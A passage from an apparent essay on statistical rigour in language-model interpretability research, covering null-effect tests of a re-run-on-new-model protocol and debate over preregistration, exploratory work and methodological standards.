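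Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions where the right answer was "no effect". In one, language models labelled peer reviews as AI-written or not, using reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available. In the other, the models compared people's food diaries for two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. There was no intervention between the days, so the models should have chosen the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 setups on 20 models, and counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

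| | False findings on one model | Did not recur on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

They also registered their own experiment. Six of the seven setups that had given a false finding on the previous model did not give one on the next.

The diary result may mostly reflect setups that passed on one model by luck and then failed on the next. In 31% of runs, a model guessing at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of the 100 pairs of days. A lucky setup would fail on the next model about 69% of the time even if the models had nothing in common, which is close to the 73% observed. The protocol is meant to protect against lucky selection, and it does so as well as fresh data would. But the diary experiment gives little reason to think it would stop a biased method, whose errors could carry over to every new model.

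In interpretability, the protocol would suit general claims, such as "language models choose a rhyming word before they write the line". It would not work for claims about one model's components, such as "this head in GPT-2 small copies names", because the next model has different heads. The protocol also requires public weights, and often a new set of transcoders. For claims about a type of network, researchers could perhaps register a plan and then train the network again from a new random start, which is feasible for small models.

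### Objections to the reforms

None of the proposals would forbid exploration, which has produced many of the field's best results, though some researchers worry that rules will discourage it. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework, and Vaccaro asks only that researchers label it. Poldrack and colleagues went further and wanted journals to publish exploratory studies openly, so that researchers need not disguise them as tests of a hypothesis. Problems arise when other people later cite an exploratory result as established. Most attribution graphs on Neuronpedia are presumably exploratory, but people seldom label them that way when they share pictures of them.

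Standards can also entrench a bad method, as they did in brain imaging. Thousands of researchers used faulty cluster tests because they were standard, and many who cited Lieberman and Cunningham's threshold did not apply it correctly. Lan and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision at any time, and that broad techniques such as activation patching will last long enough to be worth standardising. But researchers were always free to revise the cluster tests, and did so only after someone ran them on scans with no real effect. A guideline that recommends a method should therefore include the results of a similar test.

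Vaccaro disagrees with those who think that the common practice of sharing code in machine learning makes preregistration unnecessary. Shared code lets others repeat the final analysis, Vaccaro argues, but it does not show the versions that came before it. Someone else could try the alternatives, but few reviewers have the time.

Others would judge an explanation by whether it is useful. If changing a feature reliably makes a model more honest, they see no need to argue about statistics. Lan and colleagues reply that somebody still has to define "reliably" and check it outside the original benchmark. Méloux and colleagues argue that a test of usefulness needs a null model too. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random sparse autoencoders show why. The best of them edited facts as well as fully trained ones, so someone who only wants to edit facts can use either. But the success of the edits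 gives no reason to believe that the trained features are the ones the model uses.
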